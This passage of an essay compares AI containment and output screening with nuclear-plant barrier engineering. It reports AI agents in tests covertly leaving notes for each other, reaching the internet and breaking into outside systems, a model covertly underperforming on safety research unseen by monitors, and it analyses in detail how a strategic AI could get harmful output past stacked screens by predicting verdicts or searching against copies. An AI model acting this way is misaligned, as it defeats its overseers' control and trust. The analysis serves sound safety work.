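In May, during training runs, agents began using Artifactory to leave notes for each other, although OpenAI had not allowed them to communicate. They also found a way to reach the internet through it. An OpenAI team saw some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who dealt with an Artifactory outage in early July didn't know how significant the activity was. Staff rebuilt Artifactory, which happened to erase the notes, and restarted their cybersecurity tests. By 8 July the agents were exchanging notes and reaching the internet again.

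OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the tests. Agents that were stuck on these tasks looked for answers on other companies' systems. They broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July before anyone there knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's security staff traced it to their own tests on 20 July and announced this the next day.

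Artifactory was like an essential line in a reactor, since closing it would have stopped much of the work. It also connected sandboxes that should have been separate, as the shared exhaust stack connected two reactors at Fukushima. Copying in a set of packages beforehand through a one-way link would probably have prevented both the notes and the internet access. But the agents could then have installed only what somebody had thought to copy, which would have made some tasks harder or impossible.

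OpenAI tightened its controls and accepted that this would slow its research. It now aims to isolate risky work so that breaking into one service isn't enough to reach the internet. In late August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

### A connection left open by mistake

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that in six of these runs Claude models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The earliest of the six dated from April.

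This connection was open because Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, had misunderstood each other about internet access, not because anyone had judged it useful. Claude therefore didn't have to break out. The mistake resembles that of a nuclear plant that left exhaust valves open for about a year and a half.

Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, and Claude mostly assumed the real systems were part of the exercise. In the most serious case, it obtained passwords and other credentials, and access to several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, it published harmful software that ran on 15 real computers in about an hour. In the third, the newest of the three models stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

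Anthropic later acknowledged that it had relied largely on a single layer, the configuration of the test environment. It now recommends telling a model that it should not use the internet, rather than that it has no access, because the instruction still applies if someone has left a connection open.

Testers sometimes give a model internet access on purpose. The UK's AI Security Institute did so in a test of Claude Mythos 5, and reported on 4 August that the model had taken unauthorised actions online. A sealed sandbox would have prevented those actions, but the testers would have had to do without internet access.

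In all these tests, the developers had reduced the models' usual safeguards to find out what the models could do. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to attack the surrounding systems in such tests could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. The incidents are therefore poor evidence of how often released products would attack the systems around them, but better evidence about the enclosures, which have to hold when the other safeguards are off.

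### The European Commission's response

OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about the incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to address the risk that an AI acts outside human control.

In October the Commission asked both companies for more information, including whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission was planning formal proceedings, which could begin that month or in January. The article cited unnamed sources, and a Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. If the Commission finds a violation, it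 can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales.

The AI Act has exemptions for research, and the agents got out during internal research and testing. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. If the Commission takes that view, developers may have to justify the openings in their test environments as well as in their products.

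## Inspecting what comes out

Even a tightly restricted agent has to send something out. A list of permitted tools and addresses doesn't ensure that this output is harmless, so a person or another system has to inspect it. Nuclear plants inspect the air and water they release too, but they have the advantage of knowing what to measure.

### The alarm on a vent stack

Air from a plant's buildings leaves through a vent, often a tall stack, with a radiation monitor on it. According to Mirion Technologies (2026), which makes such monitors, the radioactive gases are typically krypton-85 and xenon-133. The alarm level follows from a limit on the dose to people nearby. In simplified form, the dose rate at the edge of the site is

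$$D = C \cdot F \cdot \frac{\chi}{Q} \cdot K$$

where $C$ is the concentration of radioactive gas in the stack and $F$ is the airflow. The factor $\chi/Q$ is the concentration at the edge of the site for each unit released per second, and $K$ converts that concentration into a dose rate. Staff set $D$ to the limit and solve for $C$. If the fans move twice as much air, the alarm has to sound at half the concentration. On the NRC's behalf, Grimes (1979), in *Offsite Dose Calculation Manual (Generic Letter 79-03)*, asked US plants for the equations behind every alarm at every release point.

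Staff can also test the monitor. The *Offsite Dose Calculation Manual* for the Monticello Nuclear Generating Plant in Minnesota requires staff to calibrate the whole instrument, including the alarm, against a known value. For a quicker check, they expose the sensor to a radioactive source and see whether it responds. Before sampling a tank of waste water for release, they isolate the tank and mix its contents thoroughly, so that a small sample represents the whole tank.

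Because $K$ differs from one gas to another, an instrument that only counts radiation indicates the wrong dose if the gas mixture isn't the one staff assumed. But staff can identify the gases by testing a sample in a laboratory.

### No such reading for text

The corresponding quantity for text, code or a design would be the harm it will do, which no instrument can measure. Counting bits is no substitute, as the extra cent on the bank's bill showed.

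Operators can also train a classifier to score each output, and hold back anything above a chosen score. Nobody can calibrate that threshold the way they calibrate a radiation alarm. Xenon-133 gives off the same radiation whichever reactor it came from, so a test source reliably stands in for the real thing. A classifier is tested on harmful texts that people have already recognised, so it may give a new kind of harm a low score. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its monitors had mostly missed work that one of its models had covertly done badly, as thezvi recounts in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

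Sampling is also less reliable for an AI's report than for a tank of radioactive material. Mixing the tank spreads the material evenly, so a small sample represents the whole. A sample of a report could miss a single false sentence on page 40 that does all the harm, and an AI could choose where to put that sentence.

Inspectors therefore have to ask narrower questions, and how much these leave out depends on the type of output:

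| Output | What goes into the check | What the check establishes | What passes unexamined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The proof and an exact statement | The statement follows from the axioms | Whether it is the right statement, and any message hidden in the proof |
| Code with a proof | The code, a specification and the proof | The code meets the specification | Anything the specification leaves out |
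| Code with tests | The code and some inputs with known answers | The code handles those inputs correctly | All other inputs |
| Designed protein | A physical sample and its target | The protein binds to the target in a laboratory | Its effects on everything else in a body |
| Strategic advice | The advice and any facts the readers can look up | The stated facts and sums are right | Whether the plan will work, and which options it omits |

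### Proofs, tests and advice

Only the formal proof has a complete checker. Mathematicians could therefore accept the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day, since they wanted to know only whether the statement was true. With code, people usually want more than they have written in the specification. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* distinguishes the gap between a program and its specification from the gap between the specification and the world, and a proof closes only the first.

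A specification for a sorting program might require only that the output be in ascending order. A program that throws away the data and returns an empty list meets this specification. People therefore have to check specifications as carefully as they check the statements of theorems. *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, a guide to F*, a language for proving that programs meet their specifications, makes the same point. The AI system in *VeriStruct* (2025) generates both specifications and proofs for parts of programs, which saves people work, but they then have to read the specifications it generates.

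Tests need no formal specification, but *The Oracle Is the Deliverable* points out that they only sample what a program does. A program that adds two 32-bit numbers has $2^{64}$ possible input pairs. A computer testing a billion pairs a second would need about 585 years to try them all.

Random tests can still put a limit on the failure rate. If a program passes all $n$ tests, testers can be 95 percent confident that it fails on less than about $3/n$ of such inputs, or one in 1,000 after 3,000 tests. But if a program fails on only one input, such as a particular date, random tests will almost certainly miss it. Ordinary mistakes sometimes cause failures like this, and a programmer who wanted to hide something could add one deliberately.

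Strategic advice is even harder to check. Suppose an AI advises a company to buy a rival. The directors can look up the rival's sales and redo the arithmetic, but they can't try out the purchase first. If it goes badly, they won't know whether the alternatives would have been worse. They could ask for a plan of small, reversible steps, or compare the AI's earlier forecasts with what happened. A good record on small questions is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show how the AI would advise on a large one where it had something to gain.

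### Proteins that bound their targets

A new protein falls between code and advice, since people can test it but can't predict everything it will do. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported laboratory tests of small proteins designed to attach to five targets. GPT-6.2 received each target's structure and where the protein should attach, and wrote code that generated a shape for it. Specialised models helped supply the amino acid sequences (the order of a protein's building blocks) and choose the candidates.

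OpenAI's partner, Onava, tested 322 candidate proteins, and 35 of them (about 11 percent) bound to their target. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) gives the results for each target. Of the 35, 18 bound to IL-17A and only one bound to TrkA.

Software had already selected these candidates as promising, yet almost nine in ten failed. The laboratory tests therefore showed what nobody could have learned by inspecting the designs on a computer. The 11 percent success rate is less informative about the AI's skill because, as OpenAI acknowledges, such rates depend on how strictly a team filters its designs beforehand and what it counts as binding.

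The definition matters because binding is a matter of degree. In the simplest case, the fraction of target molecules with a protein attached is

$$\theta = \frac{c}{c + K_D}$$

where $c$ is the protein's concentration and $K_D$ is the concentration at which half the targets are occupied. A strong binder has a low $K_D$. Suppose one protein has a $K_D$ of 1 nanomolar and another has 100. At a concentration of 1,000 nanomolar, they occupy 99.9 and 91 percent of the targets, so they look much alike. At 10 nanomolar, they occupy 91 and 9 percent.

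To measure how strongly a protein binds, a laboratory has to test it at several concentrations. Adaptyv, a testing company, used five when it measured proteins designed by Anthropic's Claude models. It didn't know which model had designed which protein, so it couldn't favour one of them. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that 354 of the project's 1,320 designs bound, about 27 percent. None of the 90 designs for one unusually smooth target bound. Both results are clear because the laboratories had a precise question to answer.

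But whether a protein binds to its target is a narrow question. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI: GPT-6.2 AI Helped Design Proteins That Bound to Targets*, notes that a protein can bind to a target without changing the target's activity. To judge whether one of OpenAI's proteins could become a drug, researchers would also have to find out what else it binds to, how stable it is and what it does in living organisms. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and a test against one target doesn't cover the other proteins. There is no sign that any of these designs is harmful, but the binding test wasn't meant to test for harm.

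### Why no program can judge all code

Code can be hard to judge, as a protein can, even though a computer does exactly what the code specifies. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice proved that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program has a given property, if the property concerns what programs do rather than how their code looks, and if some programs have it and others don't. Harmlessness is such a property under any sensible definition.

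The proof is short for a particular kind of harm. Suppose somebody has written a checker that can always tell whether a program will ever delete the user's files. Take any program $A$ and any input $x$, and write a new program $B$ with two steps:

1. Simulate $A$ running on $x$, without letting it touch any real files.
2. Delete all the user's files.

$B$ reaches the second step only if $A$ eventually finishes, so the checker's verdict on $B$ would reveal whether $A$ ever finishes on $x$. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine this in every case. If one could, somebody could write a program that used it to predict its own behavior and then did the opposite. The perfect checker therefore can't exist.

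Strictly, the theorem applies to computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so in principle a checker could go through them all. But a single gigabyte of memory has about $2^{8{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ states, which is too many to check in practice.

The theorem rules out only a checker that is right about every program, so inspection can still be useful. A checker can approve the programs it can prove harmless and reject all the others. This lets no harmful program through, but the checker has to reject some harmless ones too. Operators can choose this kind of error if they can do without the rejected programs.

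### Code in a restricted form

They lose fewer if the AI has to write its code in a form that a checker can follow. Suppose an e-mail assistant may write its plans only in a small language with no loops, and each instruction to send a message has to state the address outright. A plan with ten yes-or-no decisions then has at most $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ paths. A checker can follow every path and determine whether any sends a message to an address that isn't on the approved list. For this language, a checker can therefore always answer a question that Rice's theorem makes undecidable for programs in general.

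The language could also allow loops with a fixed maximum number of repetitions. If the inputs are limited too, a checker can in principle try every possible run. But the work grows quickly. Thirty two-way decisions can give about a billion paths, so practical checkers need to handle many paths at once.

Widely used software already relies on restrictions of this sort. Java and .NET, two platforms for running programs, can check the form of code before running it, for example to make sure it doesn't treat an ordinary number as a memory address. They don't check whether the program is useful or harmful to its users.

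Restrictions make some tasks awkward. The assistant could check the inbox up to 100 times, but it couldn't keep checking until a reply arrived. Approving the addresses doesn't restrict the text of the messages, which could still mislead the people who read them.

### A producer that has to cooperate

In March 2026, Microsoft published a formal guide to AI oracles, a term that its researchers and their university colleagues use for chatbots, classifiers and agents. They split the work between two oracles. A "creative" one writes code, and a "boring" one lets the code run only if it can prove that running it will satisfy a written set of rules.

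The researchers borrow their definitions from cryptography. An oracle is $p$-complete if its results are acceptable with a probability of at least $p$ when nobody is attacking it. It is secure if an attacker can't raise the chance of an unacceptable result by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$:

$$\Pr[\text{attack succeeds}] - (1-p) \le \varepsilon$$

If $p$ is 0.95 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, an attack succeeds at most 6 percent of the time. The researchers prove that if the creative oracle meets these definitions for one requirement, such as helpfulness, and the boring oracle meets them for another, such as harmlessness, the two together meet them for both requirements.

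This works only if the creative oracle cooperates by supplying code with enough structure, documentation and clarity of meaning for the boring oracle to verify it. Rice's theorem helps explain why, since no checker can handle every program that an uncooperative producer might write. If the boring oracle rejects whatever it can't verify, a lack of cooperation makes the system less useful but not less safe.

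The theorem assumes that the boring oracle is itself secure, which is the hardest part. The researchers suggest that this oracle may have to be about as complex as the creative one, in which case it could be just as hard to trust. They also accept that no program can fully define what is correct, useful or harmless. In their example, a user asks an AI about the next meeting and it replies that the next meeting is the one after the current meeting, which is correct but useless. Formal proof can therefore cover only rules that somebody has written precisely, such as a ban on sending files to strangers.

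Earlier work also proved that, under common cryptographic assumptions, a malicious model can hide messages in its output that a filter can't detect. The Microsoft researchers answer that such a model would not meet their definition of completeness. That is fair, but it means their theorem doesn't apply when the creative oracle is hostile.

### What inspection costs

AI agents can produce far more software than people can review, as F*'s guide observes. If a reviewer reads 400 lines an hour, a million lines take 2,500 hours, which is more than a working year. With a proof, the reviewer only has to read the specification, but proofs need maintenance. Embedded Computing Design's *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* describes code that its author had proved correct but that no longer verified under the latest version of the proving software. The code was still correct, but repairing the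 proof would take several days of focused work, and the author had put off revisiting it for years.

Inspection also causes delay. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said that its extra security checks could sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*). Such a delay can be dangerous, because an attacker may exploit a flaw while a defender waits for approval to fix it.

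The third drawback of inspection is that it can block useful output. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, found that two models refused to answer 35 to 90 percent of the questions in some of its biology tests. Some of those refusals may have been right, since knowledge about viruses can help people cure diseases or cause them. The models themselves refused, but an honest researcher loses just as much when a separate screen withholds the answer.

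A screen on an AI's outputs can easily hold more harmless outputs than harmful ones. Suppose an AI produces 10,000 outputs a day, of which 10 are harmful. A screen that catches nine in ten of the harmful outputs and wrongly holds 2 percent of the harmless ones will hold 9 harmful outputs and about 200 harmless ones, and will let one harmful output through. If people spend ten minutes reviewing each held output, the review will take about 35 hours of work a day.

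Operators could save that time by discarding everything the screen holds. If $p$ is the probability that an output is harmful, $h$ is the harm it would do and $u$ is the value of a harmless output, discarding it is worthwhile when

$$p\,h > (1-p)\,u$$

If the harm would be 1,000 times the value, operators should discard any output with more than about a 0.1 percent chance of being harmful. Near that threshold, they lose roughly 1,000 useful outputs for each harmful one they stop. Operators also need estimates of $p$ and $h$ to apply the rule. Tests can supply these for some kinds of code, but for strategic advice the estimates are mostly guesses.

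## Failure probabilities of barriers in series

No inspection catches everything, so designers often put several barriers in a row. A pipe with two isolation valves can still be shut if one sticks. To estimate how often both will fail, reactor analysts start by multiplying the two failure probabilities. The result is correct only if the failures are independent, and experience with valves and computer programs gives good reason to doubt that they are.

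### Two valves in one line

Suppose each valve fails to close once in every 1,000 attempts. The probability that both fail is

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B|A)$$

where $P(B|A)$ is the probability that the second valve fails if the first has failed. If the valves are independent, the first failure makes no difference to the second. $P(B|A)$ is then also 0.001, and the answer is one in a million.

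Multiplying the failure probabilities of the two valves greatly reduces the testing needed. As with random tests of a program, about 3,000 tests without a failure are enough to support the figure for one valve, but supporting the figure for the pair by testing them together would take about three million. Nobody is likely to run that many, so the estimate for the pair depends heavily on the assumption that the valves fail independently.

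### A shared cause

Two valves in the same line usually have a lot in common. They may come from the same factory, and the same technician may have adjusted both. Analysts can allow for this with a common-cause share, $\beta$, which is the fraction of a valve's failures whose cause also disables the other valve. If each valve fails with probability $p$, the probability that both fail is approximately

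$$P = \beta p + [(1-\beta)p]^2$$

With $p = 0.001$ and a common-cause share of 5 percent, the first term is 50 in a million and the second is about 0.9 in a million. The total is about 5 in 100,000, or about fifty times the product. A third valve of the same kind would hardly help, because this formula assumes that the shared cause disables every valve in the line. This assumption is pessimistic, since some causes would leave the third valve working.

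The correction is largest when each barrier is very reliable. If each valve failed one time in ten, a 5 percent share would raise the total only from 1 in 100 to 1.4 in 100. Serkiz's estimate of 0.31 for small leaks through two valves, which came from squaring the probability for one valve, would therefore hardly change.

### A shared unknown

The product of two valves' average failure rates can be too low even if neither valve's failure affects the other, because analysts rarely know the failure rate exactly. Suppose nine in ten valve designs never fail and the tenth fails once in 100 attempts. A valve of unknown design then fails once in 1,000 attempts on average. If a line has two valves of the same unknown design, both fail with probability $0.1 \times 0.01^2$, or 10 in a million. That is ten times the product, because if the first valve fails, the design must be the bad one, and the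 second valve then fails once in 100 attempts rather than once in 1,000.

Analysts often describe an uncertain rate with a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. An error factor of 10 means that there is only a 5 percent chance that the true rate is more than ten times the median. Bozoki and Kohut (1987), in *Interfacing Systems LOCA at PWRs*, found an average factor of 10 when they fitted such a distribution to the frequency of leaks through check valves. If both valves have the same unknown rate $\lambda$, the ratio of the correct answer to the simple product is

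$$\frac{E[\lambda^2]}{(E[\lambda])^2} = e^{\sigma^2}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{\ln 10}{1.645} \approx 1.4$$

where $E$ is the average over the uncertainty and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the rate. The ratio is about 7. For three valves it is $e^{3\sigma^2}$, or about 360.

The table shows both corrections for valves that fail once in 1,000 attempts on average:

| Assumption | Both of two valves fail, per million attempts | All of three valves fail, per million attempts |
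|---|---|---|
| Independent, with a known rate | 1 | 0.001 |
| Shared unknown rate, error factor 10 | 7 | 0.36 |
| Common-cause share of 5 percent | 51 | 50 |
| Both corrections | 56 | 50 |

With these figures, the common-cause share matters much more than the uncertainty about the rate.

### Event V

The Reactor Safety Study, which the US government published in 1975, identified an accident it called Event V, in which two failed valves could defeat the containment. Pressurized water reactors have emergency pumps outside the containment that can inject water once the reactor's pressure has dropped. The pipes from these pumps are built for low pressure, but they connect to a coolant circuit that normally runs at about 150 atmospheres. Only check valves keep the coolant from flowing back into the pipes.

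If the check valves fail, coolant rushes into the weaker pipe, which may break in the adjacent building and release the coolant outside the containment. This sequence, Event V, can happen without anyone opening a line. At Three Mile Island, by contrast, gases bypassed the containment through a line that operators had reopened.

According to an analysis and staff comments that Mattson (1981) passed on in *Event V*, an internal NRC memo, the accident drains the reactor and bypasses the containment, and the escaping steam may also disable the emergency pumps. Multiplying separate probabilities for these three failures would greatly underestimate the chance of all three happening together, because one broken pipe can cause them all.

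The Reactor Safety Study put the probability of Event V at 4 in a million per reactor per year, about 7 percent of its total for core-melt accidents. But Event V accounts for 23 percent of the risk in the analysis that Mattson passed on, which weights each type of release by the cancer deaths it would cause.

### Why leak tests help so much

A check valve can fail long before anybody notices, and the line then has only one working barrier. In 1980, Rubin, in *The Probability of Intersystem LOCA* (a LOCA is a loss-of-coolant accident), estimated the average yearly probability of Event V through a line with two check valves as

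$$Q = (\lambda_L \lambda_R + \lambda_R^2)\,T$$

Here $\lambda_L$ is the yearly rate at which a valve fails to close properly and leaks badly, $\lambda_R$ is the rate at which its disc ruptures, and $T$ is the number of years between leak tests. The formula leaves out the case where both valves leak, because staff would notice that when they pressurized the reactor.

With the Reactor Safety Study's rates of 0.0026 and 0.000088, $Q$ is 9.5 in a million if nobody tests the valves during a plant's 40-year life, and 0.24 in a million with yearly tests. Testing lowers $Q$ because a failed valve stays in service for a much shorter time, not because the valves are more reliable.

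Rubin also found that an extra valve could make the accident more likely. Some lines had a closed motor-driven valve as well as the two check valves. The closed valve could keep staff from noticing at reactor startup that both check valves were leaking. Staff then opened it every 90 days to test it, which would let coolant through the leaking check valves. Without leak tests, Rubin's estimate for this arrangement was 280 in a million, about thirty times the estimate for two check valves alone. With yearly leak tests, the two estimates were equal.

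### Criticism of the estimates

Leverenz, Garcia and Kelly (1978) broadly agreed with the Reactor Safety Study's result, but showed that its simplified formula underestimated the probability once a plant was more than five years old. They also examined three valve arrangements that the NRC treated as equally acceptable. The probability of the accident differed between them by a factor of about 10,000, and one could be worse than the arrangement in the Reactor Safety Study.

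Mattson's memo points out a more basic flaw in the earlier analyses that had found little danger in lines with three check valves. They treated valve failures as independent, ignoring shared faults in design, manufacture, installation and maintenance. In November 1980, a single design error had jammed two check valves open at the Sequoyah 1 reactor. At San Onofre 1, workers had installed a valve vertically although it was meant for a horizontal pipe, a mistake they could easily have repeated on the next valve. The NRC's staff had too little data to calculate the dependence between valve failures and judged only that it was neither very strong nor very weak.

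*Interfacing Systems LOCA at BWRs* (Chu, Stoyanov and Fitzpatrick, 1986) reports that all US plants with an operating licence on 23 February 1980 had to test their Event V valves periodically or monitor them continuously. In April 1981 the NRC ordered certain plants to begin extra checks immediately. Some also had to close a motor-driven valve temporarily.

That valve, however, was on a line that the plant might need for emergency cooling. According to estimates in the analysis, closing it at a plant like the one in the Reactor Safety Study would cut the risk of Event V by a factor of 1.5 to 20, but would double or triple the risk from a failure of emergency cooling. This was worthwhile because Event V was by far the larger risk there. At the Oconee plant the two risks were about equal, so the same change could easily have done more harm than good.

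*Interfacing System LOCAs at PWRs*, by Bozoki, Kohut and Fitzpatrick, later reassessed three plants. Its estimates for core damage with containment bypass ranged from 3 in a billion to 3 in a million per year, mainly because the plants did leak tests at different frequencies.

NRC's *Issue 105* describes three failures of the boundary between high- and low-pressure pipes in about 200 years of boiling water reactor operation, all involving staff errors. Two happened because maintenance had left a check valve open. None of the three plants had been required to leak-test these valves.

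The NRC estimated 1.5 such accidents per 1,000 reactor-years from these events and an assumed one-in-ten chance that the weaker pipe would break. Rubin's figure for boiling water reactors was 0.62, excluding human error. The difference isn't large, considering that the newer estimate is based on only three events. After more detailed studies, the NRC concluded in 1993 that the plants it had examined faced little risk from this kind of accident, and it added no requirements.

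### Valves that failed again

NRC's *Performance-Based Containment Leak-Test Program* (1995) provides some of the missing data on dependence. It covers 392 valves and similar components at the two reactors of the North Anna plant in Virginia, from 1986 onwards. Workers repaired leaks 278 times, but the repairs were unevenly spread:

| Repairs for leakage | Number of components |
|---|---|
| None | 224 |
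| One | 91 |
| Two | 51 |
| Three | 21 |
| Four | 3 |
| Five | 2 |

Twenty-six components needed three or more repairs, compared with the roughly 14 expected if the repairs had been scattered at random. The NRC estimated that a component had about a 1.3 percent chance per year of starting to leak badly, but that a component that had just done so had about a 34 percent chance of failing again within the next two refuelling outages. The corresponding chance at the Grand Gulf plant in Mississippi was 17 percent. Some of the early failures at North Anna came from machining errors that wore out the valve seats, and those failures stopped once workers had found the cause.

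These repeat failures show that a valve's past matters, but not that two valves in the same line fail together. The NRC looked at that separately. It expected all the valves on some path through the wall to leak badly about once in 26 reactor-years, but this happened three times in 27. To match the record, it assumed that whenever one valve failed, the whole path had a 5.5 percent chance of failing too. The figure for Grand Gulf was 6 percent.

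The 5 percent share in the earlier example is therefore realistic, but the evidence for it is limited. Even if the expected rate was right, three or more such leaks would occur by chance about 9 percent of the time. The Grand Gulf figure comes from a single event. The second valve also held most of the time. From mid-1988 onwards, whenever a valve at North Anna leaked badly, another valve on the same path held.

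### Programs that failed together

Software doesn't wear out, so identical copies of a program fail on identical inputs. To get something like a second valve, engineers proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write their own versions of the same program and a majority vote decides the output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

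Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs for a simple missile-defence system. Each program decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor, and had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson ran them all on the same million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a carefully checked reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that there would have been only 127 such cases if the programs had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

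The students had made some of the same mistakes. For example, a program could check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, which must be 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot one of these cases. The mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. Students at different universities also made the same mistakes, so keeping the teams apart did not prevent shared mistakes.

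The experiment used only one small program, and most of the students had less than a year of professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that the method might be less reliable than the assumption of independent failures implies, not that it was useless.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the same specification to coding agents from several companies and tested 48 of the resulting programs, written in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many of the programs had the same error, calculating the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

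Writing programs in different languages often did not prevent them from failing together. Of the 146 pairs in different languages where both programs had failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

Voting still helped. Single programs failed 387 times on average, while voting groups of three failed 131 times. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times. Voting removes an error that only one program makes, but not one that two of the three share. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have averaged less than one failure each.

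### What different designs achieve

Barriers of different designs have fewer causes of failure in common. The design error at Sequoyah, for instance, would probably not have jammed a motor-driven valve. If a different second valve cut the common-cause share from 5 percent to 1 percent, the probability that both fail would fall from about 51 to 11 in a million, which is still eleven times the product of their separate failure probabilities.

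Using different designs also reduces the problem of a shared unknown, because a high failure rate in one design is little evidence of a high rate in the other. If the two failure rates are uncertain for unrelated reasons, the extra factor of 7 disappears.

But the same crew may still maintain two different valves, and steam from a broken pipe can reach both. Two different programs may follow the same mistaken specification. A different design can also create new problems, as when the closed motor-driven valve hid leaks in the check valves.

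Using different designs doesn't justify multiplying the probabilities either. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can establish that failures are independent in software that has to be extremely reliable, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it. Knight and Leveson recommend learning from hardware designers, who look for ways several parts could fail together and change the design to prevent this.

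## Why those probabilities fail when output is optimised to pass

Engineers developed the corrections for common causes and uncertain failure rates to deal with parts that fail by accident. The same corrections can be applied to screens on an AI's output, but they correct only the average pass rate of the harmful outputs used to test the screens. A strategic sender can look for an output that passes, and if it can predict the screens well enough, it may get through every time, however low that average is.

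### Average and worst-case miss rates

Let $m(x)$ be the probability that a screen passes the harmful output $x$. An automatic screen often gives the same verdict whenever it checks the same text, in which case $m(x)$ is either 0 or 1. To measure a miss rate, testers collect harmful outputs and count how many the screen passes. If $D(x)$ is the share of output $x$ in their collection, the average and worst-case miss rates are

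$$\bar m = \sum_x D(x)\,m(x), \qquad m^* = \max_{x \in X} m(x)$$

where $X$ is the set of harmful outputs that the sender can produce. If a screen with fixed verdicts misses one of 100 test outputs, its average miss rate is 1 percent. If the sender can produce that one output, the worst-case rate is 100 percent. Testers could halve the average by adding another 100 outputs that the screen catches, but the screen would be no better.

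A valve also works worse under some conditions, such as the high pressure after a pipe break. But nothing steers an accident toward those conditions, so the valve's average performance over the accidents engineers expect is a reasonable guide to how it will perform in the next one.

With three screens, the sender needs a single output that passes them all. The two quantities become

$$\sum_x D(x)\,m_1(x)\,m_2(x)\,m_3(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_{x \in X}\; m_1(x)\,m_2(x)\,m_3(x)$$

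A common-cause share changes only the estimate of the average miss rate. If each of three screens misses 1 percent of harmful outputs and the misses are independent, the chance that all three miss the same output is 1 in a million. A common-cause share of 5 percent raises this to about 1 in 2,000. Even a share of 100 percent raises it only to 1 in 100, because all three screens can't miss more often than one of them does, so no common-cause share can describe a sender that gets through every time.

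### What reaches the second screen

Harmful outputs that pass the first screen are not a random sample for the second. Suppose a tenth of the test outputs are subtle and the rest are blunt. Each of the three screens catches everything blunt but misses one subtle output in ten, so each misses 1 percent overall. Everything harmful that gets past the first screen is subtle, and the second screen therefore misses 10 percent of it. In general,

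$$P(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first missed}) = \bar m_2 + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(m_1, m_2)}{\bar m_1}$$

The covariance, $\mathrm{Cov}(m_1, m_2)$, is positive when both screens tend to miss the same outputs. It can be negative if each screen tends to catch what the other misses, and then the pair misses fewer outputs than it would if the screens were independent.

So far the sender hasn't chosen anything. The arithmetic is the same as for two valves that share a bad design, and testers could correct for it by testing the second screen only on outputs that the first had passed. But the sender may know that subtle outputs do better and send nothing else. If it can also predict each verdict, it can send an output that it knows will pass:

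| What the sender does | Harmful outputs that pass all three screens, per million sent |
|---|---|
| Sends harmful outputs at random, and the screens are independent | 1 |
| Sends harmful outputs at random, and the screens share a weakness for subtle ones | 100 |
| Sends only subtle outputs | 1,000 |
| Predicts the verdicts and sends an output that passes | 1,000,000 |

The last row assumes that some output can pass all three screens and still do what the sender wants, which may not be true. If every text subtle enough to pass is too subtle to mislead anyone, the screens work even against a sender that knows them perfectly.

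### A million tries or one

Now suppose that the screens really are independent, and that outputs which pass all three exist at a frequency of one in a million. A sender that picks harmful outputs blindly finds one within $n$ tries with probability

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^n$$

The chance of passing at least once is about 1 percent after 10,000 tries and 63 percent after a million. A blind search is slow because passing is rare, but a sender that can predict the screens needs only one try.

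Between these extremes, a sender may learn something from each rejection. Suppose it finds out which screen rejected an output, and each screen reacts to a different feature of the text. The sender can vary one feature until the output passes the first screen, which takes about 100 tries, then hold that feature fixed and move on to the next. It needs about 300 tries in all.

The search can happen out of the operators' sight. An AI with a copy of the screens could test outputs against it and send only one that passes. Training can also act as a search if it rewards a model whenever its output passes. Operators may even run the search themselves by asking for another answer after each rejection, in which case an AI that always writes harmful answers will eventually get one through.

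### Techniques that fail under the same conditions

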